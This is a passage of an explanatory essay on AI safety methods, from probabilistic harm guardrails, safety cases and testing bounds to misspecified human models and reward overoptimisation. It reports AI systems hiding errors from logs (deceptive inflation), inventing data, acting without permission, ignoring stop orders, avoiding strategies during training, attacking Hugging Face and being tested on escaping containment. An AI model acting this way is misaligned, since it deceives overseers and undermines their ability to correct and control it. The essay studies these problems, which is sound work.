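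Suppose a dispensing machine starts with three equally likely theories about a new drug combination. It now assigns a probability of 0.90 to a theory that predicts harm in 0.1 per cent of patients, 0.08 to one that predicts 2 per cent, and 0.02 to one that predicts 30 per cent. The weighted average of the predictions is 0.85 per cent, so if the machine relied on this average and had a limit of 1 per cent, it would dispense the drugs.

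| α | Predictions kept | Bound on harm | Confidence in the bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1%, 2% and 30% | 30% | about 97% | Refuse |
| 0.05 | 0.1% and 2% | 2% | about 85% | Refuse |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 70% | Dispense |

With a million equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence would require α to be below 5 in 100 million. The machine would then keep many far-fetched theories, including some that predict harm from harmless drugs.

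Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. Once it has enough data, the machine only needs to check the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and they call the assumption of independence unrealistic.

Both results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with a nonzero probability. If the drugs are dangerous only for people with a gene that none of the theories mentions, the bound may be wrong. Russell's defence of assistance games depends on a similar assumption about people's values.

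Identifiability is also a problem, because the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A machine relying on the second theory might classify deleting patients' complaints as harmless. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the records first become inaccurate. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

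The researchers tested these guardrails on an artificial task in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and "exploded" if its reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, and the true one was always among them. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories' predictions.

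The agent therefore gave up a lot by being cautious, even in a tiny world that met the theorem's main assumption. A practical version would have to use a neural network to estimate the probabilities, because exact calculation is usually infeasible. The paper lists the effect of that network's errors as an open problem, along with the danger that the agent learns to exploit them.

### The programmes in late 2026

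Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the programme, which David Dalrymple initially directed. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI act in critical settings only with mathematical guarantees. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* described nine teams working on applications. One planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid.

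By January 2026, Dalrymple doubted that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would arrive in time. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the downsides. Under the new thesis that Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May, the programme gave up its goal of building international consensus around gatekeepers. AI had advanced faster than expected, and such a consensus had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine learning branch and moved its £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce formally verified work.

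The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write and verification has a record of success. Ammann cites an American defence programme that tested verified components, including the core of an operating system, on real systems such as a piloted helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI will reduce it. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

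Bengio is pursuing the guardrail idea at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. Its planned "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high, as Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Bengio now believes that such a predictor could also become a capable agent without losing its guarantees, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026. Critics doubt that the guarantees would be that strong in practice and worry that the system will arrive too late to matter.

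The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the newer Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. People used to break and patch secret codes repeatedly, until cryptographers defined security precisely and built methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI's founders want to do the same for AI. The comparison supports the search for better definitions, but a general definition of harm would have to cover effects on people's lives, while cryptographers usually have to define what an attacker can learn or forge. RESI also plans to study what is impossible and whether separate guarantees still hold when engineers combine systems. As of September 2026, it had not chosen its working groups' topics or leaders.

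## The case for bounded risk instead of a guarantee

Cryptography also shows the limits of proof. In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, used the history of cryptography to argue that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense. ("Friendly" was MIRI's word for aligned.) Many people believed that MIRI demanded such a proof, and Muehlhauser wrote that its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" because readers so often misunderstood it.

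In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt messages in his system could also factor very large numbers. Cryptographers called the system provably secure, although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's definition of security had not covered. Other attacks use the error messages a system returns or the electricity a computer consumes. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007, Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break, and that the four-page proof contained a mistake nobody had noticed.

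Muehlhauser concluded that a proof about AI would leave the same two doubts, because the specification might omit something people care about and the reasoning might contain an error. He still wanted proofs, which he considered more precise than any other method. He quoted a 2005 comment by Yudkowsky that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. By contrast, if each of 10,000 steps in an informal argument has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1 in 22,000.

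The possibility of error limits how much confidence any proof can justify, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, points out. If F is a failure, then

P(F) = P(F | sound proof) × P(sound proof) + P(F | flawed proof) × P(flawed proof).

Suppose a proof puts the chance of a fatal overdose at one in a billion. If one such proof in 1,000 is flawed, and a machine with a flawed proof causes a fatal overdose one time in 100, the real chance is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from flawed proofs, so proving a chance lower than one in a billion would hardly help. A program that checks proofs would help more, because it would make flawed proofs rarer.

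People can also be confident without a proof. In the discussion of *Why theorems a brief defence*, one participant said they would happily switch on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, though nobody has proved it. It is hard to find a statement about AI that deserves as much confidence.

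### Low stakes and high stakes

How much confidence people need in an AI system depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to seize control or corrupt its training before people can retrain it.

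In such a setting, nobody has to foresee every difficult case. When a new kind of case appears, the system may do badly for a while, and then engineers retrain it on what happened. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, below a constant times

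ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a machine decides the order in which a pharmacy fills non-urgent prescriptions. A bad choice adds at most 10 minutes of waiting, and retraining takes effect after 20 decisions. If the constant is 1, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 20,000 minutes, or 2 minutes per decision. Over a million decisions, the loss is at most 12 seconds per decision. But if a bad choice can kill a patient, the same formula allows up to 2,000 deaths in the first 10,000 decisions, so it offers no useful protection.

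Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for simple learning problems, in which the error has a single minimum. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof. His argument also depends on having a good objective to train on, and finding one is the problem he wanted to isolate. He adds that many low-stakes decisions can still gradually lead to disaster if people don't understand what the system is doing.

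*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. Christiano assumes that during training, engineers can ask a judge whether any sequence of observations and actions, real or invented, is catastrophic. The judge should object only if the system made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. For example, the judge should object if a dispensing machine gives penicillin to a patient who has mentioned her allergy, but not if the machine had no way to know about the allergy.

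With unlimited calls to the judge, the engineers could try the machine in every possible situation, penalise each catastrophe and repeat until none remained. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends if the learning algorithm is competent. But it would take far too long, since 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient produce about 10³⁰ situations. He therefore suggests training a second system, an adversary, to search for situations in which the first one fails. The engineers would let the machine act for real only after the adversary had failed to find such a situation some number of times in a row.

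The hope behind adversarial training is that the system won't fail in real use in a way the adversary missed. Christiano wrote that this method has serious problems and probably can't work on its own. A powerful system might also do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge, so the judge would need help from other AI systems. And people can't consult the judge before each real decision, so AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) proposes training a system that gets things right every time, or very nearly.

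### Machines that help people correct them

Christiano has also argued that an AI may not need to be exactly right at the start. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, and he expects a sufficiently corrigible system to become more corrigible over time. Suppose the pharmacist tells a machine to report every decision it is unsure about, and it reports slightly too few. She may notice the pattern from the reports it does make, and the machine will help her adjust the threshold for reporting.

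This works as long as the machine's faults don't affect its willingness to be corrected, which they did in the machines that Carey built to ignore a stop order. Christiano's claim is about how wide a range of faults can be corrected, and nobody has measured that range.

Companies already correct AI systems in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This approach suits gradual progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, but no longer does.

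### How much testing can show

The earlier test of 3,000 prescriptions is an instance of a general rule. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the pharmacist finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

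| Tests without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at 200 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 41 years |
| 1 trillion | 3 in a trillion | 14 million years |

A system that performs a million potentially fatal acts a day would need roughly the error rate in the last row. Faster testing shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tests required.

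Testers need far fewer tests if they know which cases are dangerous. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 is for a child who already takes a drug that interacts with the one prescribed. If the pharmacist tests 3,000 invented prescriptions of this kind and finds no error, the error rate among them is below 1 in 1,000. Such errors therefore affect fewer than 1 in 10 million prescriptions overall. Establishing that bound with ordinary tests would take 30 million of them. The pharmacist has to think of the dangerous case beforehand, and she has to assume that the invented prescriptions resemble real ones and that the machine behaves the same way when tested as it does in use.

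### Safety cases

A safety case combines such pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most capable AI systems be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do this.

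A safety case for the dispensing machine might have these parts:

- **Claim:** In this shop, with a pharmacist checking every bottle, fewer than 1 prescription in 100,000 gives a patient a seriously wrong drug or dose.
- **Argument:** A patient gets the wrong bottle only if the machine makes an error and the pharmacist misses it, so the two rates multiply.
- **Evidence:** The machine made no serious error in 3,000 tests, and the pharmacist caught all 300 errors that a colleague planted.

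By the 3/n rule, the machine's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 and the pharmacist misses fewer than 1 planted error in 100. Multiplying these bounds gives 1 in 100,000. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 per cent confidence. Reaching a similar bound by testing the machine and the pharmacist together would have taken about 300,000 prescriptions.

The saving depends on the assumption that the machine's real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If the machine confuses the same drugs as the pharmacist, she might miss half its errors, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Reviewers of the safety case should therefore examine this assumption most closely. Proofs can also serve as evidence. For example, the dose check at the hatch would support a claim about overdoses.

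Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how a developer might one day argue that a system slightly more capable than people is aligned. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their imagined system does AI research inside a company, where it could sabotage the work by producing false results. Because people would struggle to judge such work, the developer trains the system through debate. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims, another copy estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and the rules of the game are meant to reward honesty. The developer must then defend four claims:

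1. Training has brought both copies close to their best strategies in the game.
2. Copies that play this way make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a stated limit while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim is Christiano's low-stakes condition, and the proposed setting is designed to satisfy it. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy runs experiments in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. It doesn't put questions that involve value judgements to either copy.

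The other claims have gaps too. A system might avoid a winning strategy in training so that training doesn't reinforce it, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. A dishonest debater might also present an argument whose flaw is too hard for either copy to find. Buhl and colleagues believe a new form of debate prevents this, as long as small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer much. They say nobody can yet make a strong argument for alignment this way, although they think several independent arguments might together make a decent one.

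OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. In September 2026, it published initial guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not how a model is used afterwards. Under the guidelines, developers should penalise models that cheat, store transcripts where no agent can alter them, and run monitors that can pause a model automatically. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

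The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that following the guidelines in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but that he would not count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about the guidelines' reliance on listing risks. Any safety case has this weakness, since it offers no argument or evidence about a risk that nobody listed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had introduced safety cases by November, but could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so depended heavily on containment during training.

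### Alignment as a continuing task

A safety case describes a system in one setting, and the setting can change. Großmann argues that alignment is a continuing task and that verifying a property of a model once cannot settle it.

One of his reasons is that AI can change the values people use to judge it. Suppose a dispensing machine usually suggests the strongest painkiller its rules allow. After a few years, patients expect and ask for strong painkillers. An auditor who checks whether the machine gives patients what they want will find that it does better every year, partly because the machine has changed what they want.

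A system can also distort the data people use to check it. Großmann cites a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. When a program sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the program then sends still more police. This can happen even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

Good individual systems also don't always make a good group. Großmann describes an experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

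He therefore recommends monitoring the effects of AI on society after deployment, repeatedly reconsidering which uses to restrict, and holding the people who deploy AI accountable for it. He also wants institutions to become more resilient, and warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay these measures. He grants that approximate alignment may be enough for many applications, but rejects it as a general answer because rare failures add up.

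### The failure that nobody can count

AI companies also defend their work by appealing to low risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

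Critics of bounded risk ask how anyone would calculate the bound. Developers don't have good figures even for ordinary misbehaviour. When OpenAI published six reports of models hiding mistakes, inventing data or acting without permission, it said the reports did not show how often this happens, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, mainly the first version of Anthropic's. She found that the frameworks lacked rigorous justification for their numerical thresholds, and that tests in which people try to provoke failures have fundamental limits.

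Common failures provide evidence about some rare ones. If the pharmacist catches 99 in every 100 wrong bottles, we can estimate how many she misses from the number she catches. But counting mistakes tells us little about a machine that has a wrong aim and behaves well until it can take control.

Supporters of bounded risk can reply that the same ignorance affects proofs, since nobody knows how likely a world model is to omit something decisive. They can also try to limit the harm a failure would do instead of estimating its probability. If a system can't access anything important, people don't need to know how often it would misuse such access.

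But somebody must then show that the system can't reach anything important, and a mistake about that could be the decisive failure. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and now says the attack showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. One advantage of containment over alignment is that engineers can attack it repeatedly and repair what breaks. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. If they fail, that is useful evidence about models of similar ability, but much weaker evidence about a more capable one.

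## How wrong a model of human behaviour can be before the inference fails

Every guarantee that a machine will learn people's values assumes a model of human behaviour, and every such model is wrong to some degree. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that researchers can detect differences between people's choices and choices simulated with the standard models. Researchers call this gap between a method's assumption and the truth misspecification, and observing people for longer won't close it, because of the no-free-lunch theorem. A guarantee could still hold if a slightly wrong model always led to only slightly wrong values.

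### Three standard models

The simplest human model is optimal choice. The pharmacist always takes the best action, and picks at random when several are equally good.

The common human model from earlier sections has two versions, which differ in how she thinks about the future. In noisy choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is

P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a) / b).

Here Q(a) is calculated as if she will make no mistakes later, and b is the noise level, as in the off-switch game. If one drug is worth 2 more than the other, raising b from 1 to 5 cuts her chance of picking the better one from 88 to 60 per cent.

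In the other version, maximum causal entropy, she also values unpredictability. Her policy maximises the expected discounted sum of

r + α × H,

where r is the reward at each step, α is a weight, and H is the entropy of her choice. Entropy is zero if the choice is certain and ln k if she is equally likely to choose any of k actions. She therefore likes to keep her options open. Suppose drug X leaves one treatment available tomorrow and drug Y leaves ten equally good ones. If α is 1 and the discount β is 0.5, the ten options add 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, to the value of Y. She picks Y slightly more often than X even if X is worth 1 more today. A machine that took her for a noisy chooser would conclude that she thinks Y is the better drug.

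### A wrong noise level

A machine that has only the noise level wrong still gets her preferences in the right order. If the log odds that she picks one drug over another are 2, the machine infers a difference of 2 if it assumes b is 1 and 10 if it assumes b is 5, but either way it infers that she prefers the same drug. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the mismatch.

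The order can change if her noise level varies and the machine assumes it doesn't. Suppose the pharmacist is careful on quiet mornings and distracted on busy evenings. In the mornings she chooses between giving drug A and referring the patient to a doctor, and in the evenings between giving drug B and a referral. The machine assumes b is always 1.

| Choice | How often she gives the drug | True noise level | True value of the drug above a referral | Value the machine infers |
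|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A or a referral, mornings | 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug B or a referral, evenings | 62% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

She values drug B twice as highly as drug A, but the machine infers the reverse, because it mistakes her tiredness for a weak preference. It would still get both of the recorded choices right, but it would choose the wrong drug for a patient who could take either.

### Which errors each model tolerates

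*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows exactly which errors a machine can make about how people behave and still infer a satisfactory reward function, assuming unlimited data and an unchanged environment. Which errors are acceptable depends on whether the machine must rank all policies correctly or only find the best one.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if the machine must rank every policy | Errors tolerated if it must only find the best policy |
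|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy choice | A wrong noise level | Any mistakes, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight α | No simple description |

The middle column is very strict. The noise level may depend on what the person values, but it can't vary from one situation to another as the pharmacist's does. The last column is much looser for noisy choice and covers her evenings, but it doesn't cover systematic mistakes such as the check skipped every Friday, because on Fridays the wrong action is the most frequent.

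### How far a small error can go

These conditions don't show how bad the result is when a model is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measured this on their scale for the distance between reward functions. A distance of 1 means that two functions rank all policies in opposite orders, and most pairs are about 0.5 apart.

They proved that if a person's behaviour deviates at all from the model, nobody can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred reward and the true one. This holds for noisy choice, for maximum causal entropy, and for any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. For example, suppose one pharmacist values drug A at 100.01 and drug B at 99.99, and another values them the other way round. With b at 1, the first picks drug A 50.5 per cent of the time and the second picks it 49.5 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the model of either pharmacist's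 behaviour is enough to mistake her for the other.

This could be harmful, because the pharmacist's behaviour doesn't show that she is almost indifferent between the drugs. If she is, she loses only 0.02 when she gets the wrong one. But if b were 1,000, a pharmacist who valued drug A at 20 more than drug B would also pick it 50.5 per cent of the time, and she would lose 20 if she got drug B.

The theorem about discounting is more troubling because it also applies to people with strong preferences. Suppose the pharmacist's β is 0.49 and the machine assumes 0.5. Given a reward function that fits her behaviour under that assumption, potential shaping can produce a rival by adding 500 to the reward for one step and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next. At 0.5 the changes cancel (500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0), so the machine can't tell the two functions apart. At 0.49 they leave a difference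 of 500 − 490 = 10, which may be enough to make a different action best.

With larger stakes, the two functions can rank policies in almost opposite orders at her true discount. Her real reward function can't be close to both, so at least one is about 0.5 or more away from it, and the machine might infer that one. Skalse and Abate proved that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however close the two discounts are, unless actions don't affect what happens next. The same limit applies if the machine is slightly wrong about the effects of the person's actions. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal, and much behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

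These results are worst cases, like the ones for a changed environment. Skalse and Abate suggest that some of the theorems might not apply if designers exclude the most easily confused reward functions in advance, as long as the true one isn't among them.

### When the error stays proportionate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also start with a bad case. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and measure the machine's mistake by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability.

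Their bad case concerns actions that vary continuously, like pouring a volume of syrup. For any set of observations, any assumed model and any divergence above zero, they can construct a person who stays within that divergence of the model and whose most likely actions are the observed ones. Yet the machine's estimate of that person's θ has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Even the slightest error in the model can therefore lead to an error this large in the estimate.

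For example, suppose the pharmacist pours exactly 2.5 ml, and people whose θ is near 0 are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to pour a volume in a tiny window around 2.5 ml. If the window is a trillionth of the whole range, such pours make up only about 0.1 per cent of what these people do, so the model still describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But the one pour the machine observed is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0, and the machine can't infer this from its model. Hong and colleagues think such a failure is unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour would have to depart from the model on exactly the actions in the data.

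They then prove that the error stays under control if the true and assumed models are both strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The bound is

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence,

where the divergence is averaged over the situations that the person actually meets. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.2. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves that distance.

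The condition requires, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which even this requirement fails. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque. They also object to measuring mistakes by the plain distance between rewards, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but express opposite preferences.

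The two papers seem to contradict each other about discounting. Hong and colleagues show that if the machine assumes a discount of β and the true one is β′, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |β − β′| / ((1 − β)(1 − β′)).

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.5 and 0.49, this is about 0.16. (With discounts of 0.99 and 0.98 it is 200, which is too large to be useful.) So a small error in the discount does limited damage here, whereas Skalse and Abate proved that it can do a lot of damage.

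Both results are correct because they allow different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would single out one θ if the human model were right, and log-concavity makes the behaviour sensitive to every change in θ. Together these assumptions exclude rival reward functions like the one that moves 500 from one step to another. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function. The inference is much safer if designers already know what matters and the machine only has to learn a few weights, such as how many minutes of waiting a pharmacist would accept to avoid a certain risk. However, nobody has a short list that covers everything people care about.

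In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the machine also had to infer only one unknown number per task. In small grid worlds, this was the reward for reaching a goal, inferred from simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control. In the video game Lunar Lander, it was where the player was trying to land. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers then recorded ten real players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred landing place became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to how these people played. This is encouraging evidence about natural human mistakes, but it comes from tasks with little to learn.

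Other mistakes may fit no reward function. The 2025 paper *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* simulated 100 journeys by a driver with limited attention. It then assumed that the driver noticed everything, and searched for the rewards, noise level, rate of random choices and discount that best explained the driving. Even with all these adjustments, this standard method couldn't capture the driver's behaviour.

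### Missing information and long plans

A machine can also misjudge what a person wants because it doesn't know what the person knew. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans discussed this problem, along with the difficulty of inferring long-term plans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Suppose a patient's daughter phones to say that he can't swallow tablets, so the pharmacist gives him an expensive syrup. If the machine has no record of the call, it may infer that the pharmacist likes to sell expensive medicines.

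Long-term plans are hard to infer partly because the records may stop before the plan succeeds, and partly because small errors in the human model compound over many steps. Suppose the pharmacist studies for 50 evenings to qualify as a prescriber. If the machine's model gives each evening of study a probability of 0.9 under the correct explanation, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A rival explanation, that she enjoys textbooks, might give each evening a probability of 0.95 and the sequence about 8 per cent. The machine would then favour the wrong explanation by a factor of 15, although the two differ by only 0.05 on any one evening.

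### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data by training a neural network to turn a reward function into behaviour as the person would. In one version, the network first learned from tasks for which the researchers gave it the rewards. In another, the researchers initially assumed that the person was close to optimal.

The learned planner sometimes led to better inferences than a wrong model of the human did. But replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

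*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however poor that behaviour is. The training requires examples whose rewards are already known, so the method relies on assumptions about the choice of examples instead of a model of human behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning a person's mistakes also assume that the person's policy stays fixed.

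### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF usually models human raters as seeing everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Leon Lang and colleagues studied what happens when raters don't see everything.

Suppose the pharmacist compares two days of a dispensing machine's work by reading its logs. On both days the machine made a serious error. On Monday it reported the error and a nurse reached the patient in time, an outcome the pharmacist would value at −4. On Tuesday it left the error out of the log, an outcome she would value at −10 if she knew. From Tuesday's clean log, she reasonably concludes that there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing went wrong, so she values the day at

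0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers Tuesday about 95 per cent of the time. With full information, she would almost always prefer Monday. She reasons well from what she sees, but a reward model trained on her ratings will reward the machine for leaving errors out.

Lang and colleagues called this deceptive inflation. They also described overjustification, in which a system sacrifices too much to make its good work visible. For example, a dispensing machine might keep patients waiting while it prints proof of every check. They proved conditions under which standard RLHF must produce at least one of these two problems. If the training method knows exactly what the raters could see, it can correct for their limited view, and in some cases the ratings then determine the true values of outcomes up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains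 however many ratings people give.

### Optimising a learned reward

Even raters who see everything can give only a limited number of ratings, so a reward model always contains errors, and some answers score highly because of them.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a policy is optimised harder against a learned reward model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against those. They measured the amount of optimisation by K, the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of K, then levelled off or fell while the learned reward model's score kept rising.

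Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more data helps. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a gold model with 70 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, a language model wrote 8,192 answers. The small reward models picked the best of N answers, for many values of N, and the gold model scored their picks. With M comparisons, the highest gain in gold score closely followed

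constant + slope × √(log M).

√(log M) grows extremely slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 40 per cent, and raising it by another 40 per cent would take about 60 billion. For the smallest reward model, a formula with log M in place of its square root fitted almost equally well, so we can be less sure of the exact formula than that growth is slow. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the judgements.

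They explain the result with a simplified model in which the values of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K should therefore grow only about as fast as log(pM). For picking the best of N answers, K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. If p is 1 per cent, 3,000 comparisons justify picking the best of about 80 answers, and 300,000 justify picking the best of about 8,000. Beyond that, stronger optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may exploit the reward model's errors.

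Developers can limit the damage by combining several reward models or relying on their more pessimistic scores, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such combinations don't eliminate the problem. Aouad and colleagues could find the best N because they had the gold model's scores. A developer would instead need new human ratings to find out when to stop, and if the new raters miss the same things as the old ones, their ratings may keep rising after the answers start getting worse.

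## Whether a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes

A developer who has optimised a language model too hard against a flawed reward model can discard the result and return to an earlier version. Most of learning theory also relies on mistakes being recoverable. A typical learning algorithm tries every option, observes the results, and makes up for its bad choices later. Proofs that such algorithms perform well usually assume that no mistake is permanent, or that someone regularly resets the learner to its starting point. Some proofs instead compare the learner only with what anyone could achieve after the same mistakes. By that standard, a dispensing machine that has poisoned all its customers can still get a perfect score, because no machine could do better with no customers left.

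In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a "trap" if it causes a lasting loss however well the learner behaves afterwards. She notes that algorithms that learn a wide range of environments by random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A cleverer algorithm alone can't ensure that a learner avoids irreversible mistakes. Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs that the machine has never seen. One will cure her and the other will kill her, and nothing in the machine's records shows which. Whatever rule the machine uses to choose, its chance of killing her is at least 50 per cent either when the first drug is the lethal one or when the second is.

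The machine therefore needs some information that doesn't come from trial and error. Designers could write it down in advance, but much of what a pharmacist knows is hard to put into a formula. The alternative is a mentor, a trusted person the machine can ask what to do. Several researchers have worked out how much safety a mentor can provide and how often the machine has to ask.

### Surviving every round

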